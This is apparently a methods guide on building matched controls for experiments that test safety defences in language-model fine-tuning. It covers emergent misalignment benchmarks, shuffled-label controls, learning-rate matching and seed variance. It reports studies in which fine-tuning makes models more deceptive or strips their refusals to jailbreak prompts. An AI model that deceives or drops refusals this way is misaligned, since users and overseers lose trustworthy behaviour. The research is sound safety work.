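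On this scale, the controls shifted little on average (−0.023, against 0.233 for the misaligned adapters). The one outlier was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. The paper treats this as a possible confound, because part of Ministral's shift after insecure-code training may come from training on code in general.

There are at least two other explanations. Something in the secure-code prompts may have affected this model, and the insecure-code comparison cannot reveal it because the prompts differ. The run may also have gone badly by chance. Ministral was the least stable model in the benchmark. Over the thirteen misaligned datasets, it had the largest average shift, 0.565, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 percentage points. Each control was a single run, so a chance result would look the same as a real effect of code.

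Nothing similar happened to the other seven models trained on secure code, all of which stayed at or below 0.090. That counts against a general effect of code training, though not against one specific to Ministral. It is suggestive that the outlier fell on the only dataset without matched prompts, but that dataset supplied eight of the 104 controls, so an outlier landing at random would fall there about 8% of the time. Retraining Ministral on secure code with several seeds would test the chance explanation. Pairing the original insecure-code prompts with secure solutions would remove the difference in prompts. (The benchmark's collection also has a control in which users request the insecure code for teaching, which has complications of its own.)

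### The same prompts with different answers

The other twelve EMERGE datasets have controls of this tighter kind. Both versions of each dataset use the same prompts, such as requests for advice about cars, careers or finance, but one pairs them with misaligned answers and the other with sound ones. None of the 96 controls built this way had a shift above 0.090.

Matching the training prompts rules out their subject, wording and format as causes of the difference. The matched controls also behaved almost as before on EMERGE's test prompts. This answers the objection that those prompts, which target specific bad behaviours, act as jailbreaks to which any fine-tuned model is more vulnerable.

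A third explanation is that misaligned training makes models less able. A model that can no longer recall the right answer will score worse on hallucination even if its willingness to mislead hasn't changed. The control accounts for this only if it loses a similar amount of ability, which has to be measured. On three tests, covering science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, models trained on misaligned answers lost 1.36 percentage points on average, while the controls gained 0.14. This gap of 1.5 points is small, and capability loss correlated only weakly with the behavioural shifts, so lost ability is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

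Using the same prompts does not control for differences between the two sets of answers. In the usual setup, which EMERGE follows, the training loss covers only the answers. The prompts affect what the model learns, but the model is not trained to produce them. Two datasets with identical prompts can therefore share none of the text that the model is trained to produce. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance rose far less when a small Llama model had written the answers to the same questions, even though neither set of answers was designed to be safe or unsafe.

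For a defence, this means the two sets of answers should match in as many respects as possible. One way to do this is to have the same model write both sets under instructions that differ only in the protective property. The experimenter can then compare the sets for length, tone, vocabulary and number of refusals, and fix any imbalance before training.

#### When the control improves

A control trained on good answers may end up better than the starting model. EMERGE's results for deception are the clearest case:

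| Behaviour | Shift, misaligned answers | Shift, control answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |

The deception test puts pressure on a model to deny a fact that it knows or has been told. The starting models did so in between 40% and 70% of scored answers. Training on misaligned answers raised the rate and training on sound answers lowered it, so the two models moved apart from both sides:

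$$0.429 - (-0.114) = 0.543$$

The difference is therefore larger than the shift that misaligned training produced. About a fifth of the difference comes from the control becoming less deceptive than the starting model.

The scale makes this change look larger than it is. If a model starts with a deception rate of 60%, the rate can rise by at most 40 points, so a shift of −0.114 is a fall of less than five percentage points. The scale is also lopsided, since an increase can never count for more than 1, but the same model's shift would be −1.5 if it stopped deceiving altogether. When a behaviour is common at the start, an improvement in the control can therefore contribute a good deal to the difference.

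Whether to use 0.429 or 0.543 depends on the claim. The figure of 0.429 measures how much more deceptive a model becomes after training on bad answers. A developer who will train on these prompts anyway, and is deciding how carefully to check the answers, needs 0.543, which compares bad answers with good ones to the same prompts. Neither figure compares bad answers with neutral ones, because good answers appear to have an effect of their own.

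The problem is worse for defences that teach refusal by pairing dangerous requests with refusals, because no answer to a dangerous request is neutral. Training the control model on helpful answers to the same requests attacks its safety training, and subtracting its score would greatly inflate the defence's apparent effect. Evasive or irrelevant answers, like refusals, teach the model not to help. It is better to give up matching the prompts exactly and train the control model on ordinary answers to harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

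### The same data with shuffled labels

In many training sets, each example has a label, such as a safety rating, a preference between two answers, or a plus or minus. Shuffling the labels preserves the text and the number of times each label occurs, but breaks the link between each example and its label. If the model improves as much with shuffled labels as with real ones, the improvement did not require the information in the labels.

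Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used such a control in an experiment that was not about safety. Kirin wanted to train a kind of internal switch for correctness into a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passed each token through its layers four times. While a LoRA adapter learned from examples, Kirin added a fixed vector to the model's activations for correct answers and subtracted it for incorrect ones. If the adapter learned this association, adding the vector later should make correct answers more common. The control was a second adapter trained the same way but with the plus and minus signs shuffled.

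On 90 held-out questions, adding the vector raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points with the real adapter and lowered it by 1.1 with the twin. The difference of 1.9 points has a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 8.1, so the experiment found no clear benefit but could easily have missed a modest one. It was also limited to one vector and 147 training steps per adapter.

The twin was more informative about the loss of accuracy. Without the vector, the real adapter's accuracy was 9.4 points below the original model's, and the twin's was 7.2 points below. Most of the loss therefore came with training that contained no usable link between the vector and correctness, so it cannot be attributed to that link.

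Shuffled labels can also show that the assumed baseline is wrong. In another experiment, Kirin trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick the best of several candidate answers. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33% and 42%, although they should have done no better than random guessing, which would succeed 28% of the time. Kirin could not find out why. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, 12 points above chance but only about 6 above its own shuffled control. Kirin fitted each shuffled control only once, and several shuffles would have shown how much the baseline varies.

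A defence might train a model to write a risk rating, "high" or "low", before each answer. The control would then be trained on the same prompts and answers, but with the ratings shuffled. Suppose the starting model refuses 60% of dangerous requests, the control 72% and the defended model 85%. Training with uninformative ratings accounts for 12 of the 25 percentage points gained, perhaps because of the answers in the training data or the habit of writing a rating first. Correct ratings account for the other 13.

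Shuffling works for labels that can be moved between examples and still make sense, such as ratings, signs and preferences between answers. It is usually unsuitable for whole answers, because a model trained on mismatched questions and answers learns to be incoherent, which can affect its safety score for the reasons already described. Shuffling refusals among requests would also pair some dangerous requests with helpful answers, which brings back the problem of a control that acts as an attack on the model.

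Shuffling the labels may also leave the control closer to the starting model after the same number of steps. If half the preferences favour one kind of response and half favour the opposite, their effects on the weights partly cancel. A small change in the control's score could then mean only that the model changed little overall.

### One element changed

The strictest control keeps the same data and training losses and changes one element of the procedure. This is the natural choice when the defence changes the training method. Li and colleagues compared SaLoRA with ordinary LoRA on the same 5,000 Alpaca examples, so the data could not explain the four-point gap in refusals. If the defence instead adds a protective term to the loss, as Booster does, the control would be the same run without that term.

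*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) isolated the effect of the state the model is in while it learns. The paper's defence is meant for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It tries to teach a behaviour that stays dormant in the released model and appears once someone has tampered with the weights to remove the model's refusals. It trains this behaviour while simulating the tampering. A control needs to test whether ordinary training on the same examples, without the simulation, would also produce a behaviour that survives the attack.

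To answer it cleanly, Russinovich replaced the real behaviour with a harmless one. Qwen3-14B learned to write a marker, a fixed string of text, in response to certain prompts. Both arms had the same additional losses, which preserved refusals and kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original's. The only difference was the state in which the model learned the marker. Each arm had three seeds, with 101 held-out prompts per seed. The table shows how often the marker appeared:

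| State while learning the marker | Released model | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Unmodified model | 78.31% | 0.14% |

Ordinary training produced a marker that appeared in the released model and vanished after the attack. Training under the simulated attack produced a marker that appeared only after the attack. The difference is far too large to be noise. The examples and losses cannot explain it because both arms shared them, and a failure to learn cannot explain it because both arms learned the marker.

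The table also shows why a control needs to be tested in every condition the claim covers. Testing only on the released model would suggest that the control learned the marker and the other arm failed.

This clean comparison supports only a narrow conclusion. It cannot show the effect of the losses that both arms share, because neither arm omits them. It also concerns a marker, and Russinovich states that it does not establish the same contrast for the defence's intended behaviour. The main results for that behaviour compare defended and undefended models after both have been attacked. The undefended models had no further training before the attack, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the simulated attack from that of the rest of the training. One additional run provides a little more evidence. The preference-training stage had almost no effect when it started from the original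 model, without the supervised stage that normally comes first. Preference training alone is evidently not enough, although the run was an ablation and still contained part of the defence.

Changing one element can still leave two explanations for a result if the claim is more specific than the change. *One Risk Down, Another Up* provides an example in its attempt to reduce the side effects of defences. The researchers identified neurons that seemed to influence both the targeted risk and the one that had increased. They repeated the defence training with the same data and objective, but froze the weights attached to those neurons. On Llama-3.2-1B, freezing 83 neurons reduced the misuse score after NPO from 0.502 to 0.419, compared with 0.371 before any training.

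That comparison supports the claim that freezing these neurons helped, but it does not show that these particular neurons mattered, because freezing any 83 might weaken the side effect. A further control would freeze 83 random neurons from the same layers. The researchers ran a similar check in a related experiment, where they left the defended model's weights unchanged and restored the chosen neurons' original activations while the model processed a prompt. This reversed 94.8% of the increase in a stand-in measure of misuse. Restoring random sets of the same size, matched by layer and typical activation, reversed none of it on average. This result makes it more plausible that the choice of neurons also mattered for freezing, although the experiment did not test freezing.

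### Starting from the rival explanation

The right control depends on which alternative explanation is being tested, so a tighter control is not always better. The marker experiment could not test whether the shared losses caused the effect, and a GSM8K control would be enough to test whether any fine-tuning raises misuse. The practical rule is to identify the most plausible explanation other than the defence, then build a control to which that explanation applies equally. If the control shows the same effect, that explanation is sufficient; otherwise it fails, at least for that model and test.

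For instance, if someone suspects that a safety dataset works only because its answers are short and formal, the control should have short, formal answers without the safety content. Mathematics problems would not work as a control, even with the same number of training steps, because they lack that style. *Constitutional adapters* matched the register of its comparison text, which led to the suspicion that the register itself contributed to the effect.

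When there are two rival explanations, one control often cannot deal with both. NPO's effect on misuse in Llama-3.2-1B is a good example. The GSM8K control differs from the defended model in its text and in its loss, which leaves two of four possible combinations untested:

| Misuse score | Ordinary training loss | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 0.35 (GSM8K) | Not tested |
| Text to be forgotten | Not tested | 0.50 |

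One new control would train on the text to be forgotten with the ordinary loss. If its misuse score were also near 0.50, exposure to that text would be enough to explain the increase. The other would apply the NPO loss to harmless text of a similar kind, and a score near 0.50 would suggest that the loss caused the increase. If both controls stayed near 0.35, the increase would require the text and the loss together. Neither control alone could establish this. The first, for example, would show that the text was not sufficient, but not whether the loss was.

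An experimenter who can run only one of these controls should use existing evidence to choose it. RMU, another unlearning method, lowered misuse on the same model by 8.4% when used as a privacy defence. If RMU was trained on the same text as NPO, the text alone is an unlikely cause of NPO's effect, and applying the NPO loss to harmless text is the more useful control.

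## Matching the training run

Once experimenters have settled the control's data, they have to train both models in the same way. Papers often cover this with a phrase such as "identically fine-tuned", which leaves a good deal unstated. Any setting that differs between the arms is a rival explanation for the result, just as a difference in the data would be. At a minimum, the phrase should cover the following:

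| Setting | What goes wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The models may already refuse at different rates before training |
| Trainable weights | One model can drift further from its safety training |
| Optimiser, weight decay, gradient clipping | The same data produces different updates |
| Learning rate and schedule | A gentler rate can preserve refusals and pass for a defence |
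| Batch size | Over the same number of epochs, a larger batch gives fewer updates |
| Steps, examples and tokens | One model gets more training |
| Chat template and maximum length | One model learns a different format, or loses the ends of long examples |
| Data order | The arms see comparable examples at different stages of training |
| Seed | One arm may get luckier random choices |
| Hardware and numerical precision | Machine differences coincide with the defence |
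| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | One model may be judged at its best moment and the other at an arbitrary one |

Some of these mismatches can produce an effect as large as a published defence's. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and found an attack success rate on AdvBench of 15.96% after full fine-tuning and 3.72% after LoRA. A useless defence applied with LoRA would therefore seem to lower the rate by about 12 percentage points if the control were fully fine-tuned. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) had a similar mismatch in its main results, which used LoRA for the new defence and full fine-tuning for a rival one. The researchers addressed this by training both defences both ways.

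Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates. One epoch on Dolly's 14,400 or so examples takes about 900 updates with a batch size of 16, but only 56 with a batch size of 256. Kim and colleagues found that larger batches generally preserved safety better. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), however, harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20 when the model trained on 100 selected Dolly examples. Because batch size has no steady effect on safety, experimenters cannot correct for unequal batch sizes afterwards.

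### A model protocol

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) give an example of careful matching in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning rather than testing a defence, but the problem is the same. They trained models of about 400 million parameters to label user prompts as safe or unsafe.

Every arm trained on the same 29,095 rows for 1,818 steps, one pass in batches of 16. The researchers set the seed before building each model, so runs with the same seed had the same batch order and the same initial values for any new weights. They evaluated at fixed points (250, 500, 750 and 1,818 steps) and never chose a checkpoint by its score. All runs used the same model of GPU. The researchers divided the runs among machines by seed rather than by arm, so that a faulty or unusual machine would affect both sides of the comparison. Renting the computers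 for the whole project cost $88.60, though larger models would cost far more.

Two runs with the same seed and settings could still end with slightly different weights, because the default GPU routines are not deterministic. The software has a deterministic mode, but training in that mode diverges from training in the default mode within the first few steps, so both arms need to use the same mode.

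Alderete and colleagues also list errors from their pilot runs that produced no warning and left the results looking plausible:

- The LoRA library reports an error only if it recognises none of the layer names in its settings. If some are misspelled, it silently trains fewer layers.
- The chat template and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can each add a start marker, so the model receives two.
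- A GPU can use a less precise form of multiplication even when the settings ask for full precision.
- A short run is not equivalent to an early checkpoint of a longer one. At one seed, their scores differed by 5.5 percentage points.

They wrote software to catch these errors, but another still got into the main experiment. The settings for one arm listed only the last layer of a new classification head, so the rest of the head stayed at its random initial values. They corrected the settings and retrained the arm. This is a reason to compare what each run actually did (the layers it trained, the number of trainable weights, the exact text of a formatted example) as well as the settings files.

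Their experiment also shows why equal steps and examples do not guarantee equal training. In one arm, the model learned to write only a verdict, so it trained on two tokens per row. In another, it learned to write a verdict and a one-sentence reason, about 37 tokens per row. With LoRA, adding the reason raised accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%.

To test whether the extra tokens were enough, the researchers replaced every reason with the same sentence, which was the length of an average reason. Accuracy was then 78.2%, so length alone did not explain the gain. But the model learned this sentence within a few hundred steps, and it then contributed almost nothing to the loss. Accuracy was 81.1% with reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label, which remained hard to predict throughout training. A control can therefore have as many tokens as a defence and still give the model much less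 to learn. This matters for refusals, which are often short and repetitive. An experimenter should report the number of answer tokens in each arm and how the loss on them changes during training.

### Should the learning rates be equal?

Alderete and colleagues deliberately left one setting unequal. They used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, because earlier work had found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. In their main comparison, on the version of the model that reads the whole prompt at once, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a gap of 2.06 points (90% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.95).

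They then tried six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and scored them on separate validation data. Each method did best at a quarter of its original rate. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its original rate than at its best one, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. When they repeated the main comparison at the selected rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points, so the apparent advantage of full fine-tuning had come from a rate that suited LoRA badly.

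Giving both methods the same rate would not have been fairer. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared plain LoRA with several variants over a wide range of rates. One variant, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the largest components of the original weights. These are the accuracies of Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
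|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 |

At the same learning rate, PiSSA can look 4.6 points better than plain LoRA or 4.3 points worse. When each uses its own best learning rate, they differ by 0.2 points. The best rate also depends on the batch size. For plain LoRA, it rose from 0.0002 with a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 with a batch size of 128.

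If a defence changes only the training data, using one learning rate for both arms is reasonable, ideally with a check at a second rate. If it changes the loss or the way the weights update, the arms should instead share a procedure for choosing the rate. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026) give a good example in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, which compares versions of LoRA that freeze one of the two adapter matrices and train the other. For most configurations, they tried six rates with two seeds each and kept the one with the best validation score. If the best rate was at the edge of the range, they extended the range, and if two rates scored within half a point of each other, they ran three more seeds.

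Their arms also had unequal numbers of trainable weights. On one model, the better version had 1,290,240 and the weaker one had 1,017,856. They therefore ran controls in which the weaker version had at least as many trainable weights as the better one, and the better version kept its advantage. An adapter of the better kind with only 645,120 trainable weights also scored 53.50%, compared with 44.65% for a larger adapter of the weaker kind. This last comparison was not planned in advance and uses results from two experiments, but it is consistent with the controls.

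In safety experiments, the learning rate that is best for the task may be bad for safety. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ generally improved task accuracy but greatly increased the loss of safety in three models. If a search for accuracy selected the lower rate for the defended model and the higher one for the control, part of the defended model's better safety score would come from the lower rate. Training both arms at both rates would separate the defence's effect from that of the learning rate.

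### Equal tuning effort

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on it. They may try dozens of settings for a defence and then run the control once, with settings from an earlier paper. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate.

Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and other training settings of plain fine-tuning, without adding any safety data. On Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Dolly, this cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%. A defence that mixed safety examples into the training data reached 4.81%. The defence lowered the attack success rate by about 11 percentage points relative to the untuned control but did not lower it relative to the tuned one.

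Stronger defences can still outperform tuned fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-3B, A-GEM, which uses safety examples to restrict each update, reached 2.50%, which was 61 points better than plain fine-tuning with the usual settings and 11 points better than the tuned version. Tuning also lowered Qwen's score on harmless prompts from 88.57 to 80.00. The comparison may now be a little unfair to the defences, since Kim and colleagues report no tuned versions of them.

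Trying more settings also gives more chances for a lucky result. Suppose ten settings of a defence are equally good and the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$. If that variation follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten will on average look better than a single control run by about

$$1.54\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of three percentage points, selecting the best setting produces an improvement of 4.6 points by itself. The remedy is to choose settings on one set of harmful prompts and measure the result on another, with new training runs. Alderete and colleagues ran into this problem when they first searched for LoRA's learning rate using the test data. The gains were between 1.04 and 1.34 points, but choosing the best rate on the test data could have produced 1.03 points by itself, so they moved the search to validation data.

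Tuning the defence and the control with equal effort means giving both the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing among them. A defence with an additional setting, such as the weight of a protective loss term, needs more trials to search its settings as thoroughly. The control should get the same number of trials, used to tune the settings it has.

Researchers who cannot run a full search can at least check whether the conclusion changes with the learning rate. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety methods survive harmless fine-tuning, chose its training settings after trying rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. Standard methods were less robust at the highest rate, while one called UCE held steady. The ranking stayed broadly the same across the range, so these results are stronger evidence for the ranking than for the size of any one effect.

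An undertuned control may also explain part of the gain that Alderete and colleagues found from adding one-sentence reasons to the verdicts. The control, trained on verdicts alone, scored 1.67 points higher at half the original learning rate. They did not retrain the model with reasons at that rate, so its true advantage could be closer to 2.3 points than 4.

### Matching what goes in or what comes out

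So far, matching has meant training both models with the same number of steps, examples and tokens. An experimenter can instead match what the training achieved, for example by comparing the models when they reach the same task accuracy. The choice matters most when a defence slows learning.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue for anchoring the comparison to capability. Developers fine-tune a model to improve its performance on a task, and they normally choose the learning rate, adapter size and stopping point by that performance. A safety result from a model that has barely learned the task, or has trained for an arbitrary number of epochs, has little relevance to them. Anchoring also gives research groups a common basis for choosing settings. But it requires a task with checkable answers, which general instruction sets such as Alpaca lack.

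Their comparison of plain LoRA with SafeLoRA shows what can happen without such an anchor. For each model and task, they had four adapter settings and five epochs, and therefore 20 checkpoints to choose from. For plain LoRA they chose the most accurate checkpoint. For SafeLoRA they made two choices, the most accurate checkpoint and the least harmful one. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentages, were:

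| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers | Science10k accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.94 | 5.11 | 48.07 | 5.11 |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46 | 6.93 | 74.07 | 3.62 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 | 69.93 | 6.72 |
| SafeLoRA, least harmful | 49.73 | 2.50 | 67.73 | 3.29 |

On the mathematics task, the least harmful SafeLoRA model gained less than four points of accuracy over the starting model, while plain LoRA gained more than 22. Its added safety came largely from giving up the improvement that the developer wanted. The most accurate SafeLoRA model is much stronger evidence for the method, because it gave less than half as many harmful answers as plain LoRA at almost the same accuracy.

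On the science task, whether SafeLoRA appears safer than plain LoRA depends on which checkpoint the researcher picks. SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint is 0.33 points less harmful than plain LoRA, but its most accurate checkpoint is 3.10 points more harmful. Only the second comparison is fair, because plain LoRA's checkpoint was also chosen for accuracy. A researcher who reports the safest checkpoint of a defence should also report the safest checkpoint of the control.

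Even with the adapter setting fixed, harmfulness depends on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. By the fifth epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before training, and only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average. A defence tested after one epoch would therefore have much more damage to prevent than the same defence tested after five.

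This pattern does not always hold. At a high learning rate, Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed high over further epochs. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that even for mathematics and code, the updates that improved the task mostly pointed away from those that preserved safety, which gives a reason to expect Kim and colleagues' result. The choice of measure may matter too. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth epochs, but compliance with unsafe requests rose. A result from a single stopping point is therefore weak evidence about other training lengths.

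#### The objection to matching on results

Task accuracy is a result of training, and the defence may have changed it. Matching on accuracy can therefore remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure, or add to it.

Let $s_D(n)$ and $s_C(n)$ be the attack success rates of the defended model and the control after $n$ steps. Let $m$ be the step at which the control has the accuracy that the defended model reaches at step $n$. Then

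$$s_D(n) - s_C(n) = \underbrace{[s_D(n) - s_C(m)]}_{\text{difference at equal accuracy}} + \underbrace{[s_C(m) - s_C(n)]}_{\text{effect of stopping the control earlier}}$$

Suppose both models train for 1,000 steps. The defended model reaches 60% accuracy with an attack success rate of 8%, and the control reaches 70% accuracy with a rate of 20%. The control passed 60% accuracy at step 400, when its attack success rate was 14%. The defended model's attack success rate is therefore 12 points lower than the control's at equal steps, but only six points lower at equal accuracy. A developer could have obtained the other six-point reduction without the defence, by stopping training at step 400.

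If harmfulness peaks early, the correction goes the other way. If the control's rate were 26% at step 400, the defence would appear to lower the rate by 18 points at equal accuracy, but six of those points would come from measuring the control while its harmfulness was temporarily high.

The objection is even stronger for matching the distance between a model's weights and their starting values. Kim and colleagues found that models further from the start tended to have higher attack success rates. Their defence, which averages the weights during training and is meant to limit this distance, reduced the rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2.70%. If distance is what matters, stopping the control at the same distance would make the defence appear to do nothing. That conclusion would be wrong, but the result would help explain how the defence works. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, since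 an L2 penalty, a more common way of restraining the weights, lowered the rate only to 14.42%.

Matching on loss has similar problems, and a protective loss term makes the total losses incomparable. If models are matched on loss, it should be their loss on held-out task examples, calculated the same way for both.

To support a claim about what a defence causes, the main comparison should use the same training inputs for both models, because the experimenter sets those before the defence can affect anything. The experimenter should also report both models' accuracy alongside their safety scores. If the accuracies differ noticeably, a second comparison at equal accuracy shows whether the defence offers more than a shorter training run would. For a claim about which finished model a developer should use, the comparison at equal accuracy can come first.

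A control for this second comparison should have its own learning-rate schedule. Many runs lower the rate gradually to zero, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is an unfinished model. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of training methods could change several times while the rate was falling. In the imagined case, training a new control with a schedule that ends at step 400 would be better than using the old run's checkpoint.

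### Defences that need more computation

Some defences need more computation per update than ordinary fine-tuning. TAR, for example, simulates several steps of an attack before each change to the model. If the defended model and the control are both trained for 1,000 updates, the defended run may therefore use several times as much computation.

The defence's extra computation does not by itself spoil the comparison. It affects the model only through the updates it produces, and those are part of the defence. If a control calculated the same simulated attack and discarded the result, its weights would be the same as if it had never done the calculation. The control should therefore have the same number of ordinary updates as the defended model. Giving it three times as many steps to match the defence's computation would also triple its task training, which can raise or lower harmfulness.

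To show that the defence is worth its extra compute, researchers need a different control, one that uses the same total compute in whatever way helps most. That could mean training for longer or trying several learning rates. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, trying several learning rates was enough to match one defence. A separate control is unnecessary when the difference in compute is small. Wen and colleagues mainly compared training methods by the number of tokens they needed, reasoning that the extra compute per step could be kept below 10%.

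### A completed matching table

In an imagined example, a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations and wants to know whether adding refusals lowers the attack success rate. Each arm trains on 8,800 examples for two epochs in batches of 16, which gives 1,100 steps.

| Setting | Defended model | Control model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Instruct model, version recorded | Same file | Same |
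| Task data | 8,000 conversations | Same conversations | Same |
| Tested component | 800 dangerous requests with refusals | 800 similar-looking harmless requests with ordinary answers | Different by design |
| Trainable weights | LoRA, rank 16, all linear layers | Same layers and number of weights | Same |
| Optimiser | AdamW, weight decay 0.01, clipping at 1.0 | Same | Same |
| Learning rate | 0.0001, falling to zero | 0.0001, falling to zero | Chosen by the same search: four rates, two seeds each, best validation accuracy |
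| Batch size and steps | 16; 1,100 | 16; 1,100 | Same |
| Answer tokens seen | 1.76 million | 1.79 million | Within 2% |
| Format | Model's own chat template, up to 1,024 tokens | Same | Same; first ten formatted examples checked |
| Data order | Shuffled by seed | Same order, with harmless requests in the refusals' places | Same |
| Seeds | 1 to 8, not used in the search | 1 to 8, not used in the search | Same |
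| Hardware | Seeds 1–4 on machine A, 5–8 on machine B | Same division | Same |
| Checkpoint | Step 1,100 | Step 1,100 | Fixed in advance |
| Task accuracy | 81% | 83% | Reported, not matched |
| Second comparison | Step 1,100, 81% accuracy | Separate 800-step runs, 81% accuracy | Matched on accuracy |

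## How many training runs are needed and how to analyse them

The customer-service example above gives each arm eight seeds. Whether eight are enough depends on how large an effect the company hopes to detect, how much models trained with the same recipe differ from each other, and how noisy the measurement of each model is.

### Sources of noise

A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four instruct models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature sets how random the draw is). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature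 zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds because of small hardware differences and an inconsistent judge.

Testing only at temperature zero removes most of this noise but measures a different behaviour. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends testing at the temperature of interest and averaging several answers per prompt. In his example, averaging two answers per prompt instead of using one cut the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four cut it by half.

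The choice of prompts adds more noise, because any test set is a sample of the requests people might make. For a refusal rate $p$ measured on $m$ unrelated prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With 440 prompts and a rate of 50%, that is 2.4 percentage points.

Averaging over more answers does not remove a judge's consistent bias. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels. On two conversation benchmarks, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between judges contributed more variance than prompts or answer sampling. A constant bias cancels when the same judge scores both arms, but a judge that misses some refusals shrinks the difference between them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) audited its judge and corrected the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.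 If missed refusals explain the whole correction, the judge missed about 35% of them, and a true difference of ten points between two arms would appear as 6.5. The bias is worse if the defence changes how the model words its refusals, because the judge may then miss more of them in one arm.

#### Variation between training runs

In their most extreme case, Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point spread between five runs of one recipe. The share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly for four epochs. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the range reflects both differences between the models and randomness in sampling the answers.

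The variation also depends on what is measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with three recipes, using two seeds for each. Over the first twelve epochs, the largest gap between seeds was 0.023 for the rate of unsafe answers but 0.080 for the rate of refusals of harmless prompts. If the underlying variation differs in the same proportion, detecting a change of the same size takes about twelve times as many runs for refusals as for unsafe answers.

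In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026), repeating a run made the comparison between defences less clear. The experimenters combined Booster with Vaccine, a defence that trains a model to stay safe when its internal activations are disturbed. They then fine-tuned the defended models on harmful examples and counted refusals on ten harmful prompts. The model with Booster alone refused five prompts, and the model with both defences refused two. In a second run of the combination with identical settings, the model refused four. The experimenters did not fix the sampling seed, so the two-prompt difference between those runs could have come from the training or the sampling. Their composite safety score was 72 in one run of the combination and 81 in the other, compared with 82 for Booster alone.

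A reported spread across seeds is hard to interpret without knowing what the seed controlled. In most experiments in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a new seed changed the training examples, the test prompts, the initial adapter weights and the batch order. A spread across such seeds includes some noise from the choice of prompts. Fraser and colleagues used the same 440 prompts throughout, so their spread does not include this noise.

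#### Variation between starting checkpoints

Chang and colleagues measured how much the rate at which a safety-trained model fails to refuse jailbreak prompts depends on the pretraining run that produced its starting checkpoint. They took three one-billion-parameter base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets and gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. The pretraining data accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in the failure rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), the particular base model for 32% (16% to 59%) and the order of the safety-training examples for 19% (11% to 37%).

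Two models were more alike in which prompts they failed to refuse when they shared a base model. Their non-refusal rates on individual prompts then had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 when the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, only slightly above the 0.779 for base models pretrained on different data.

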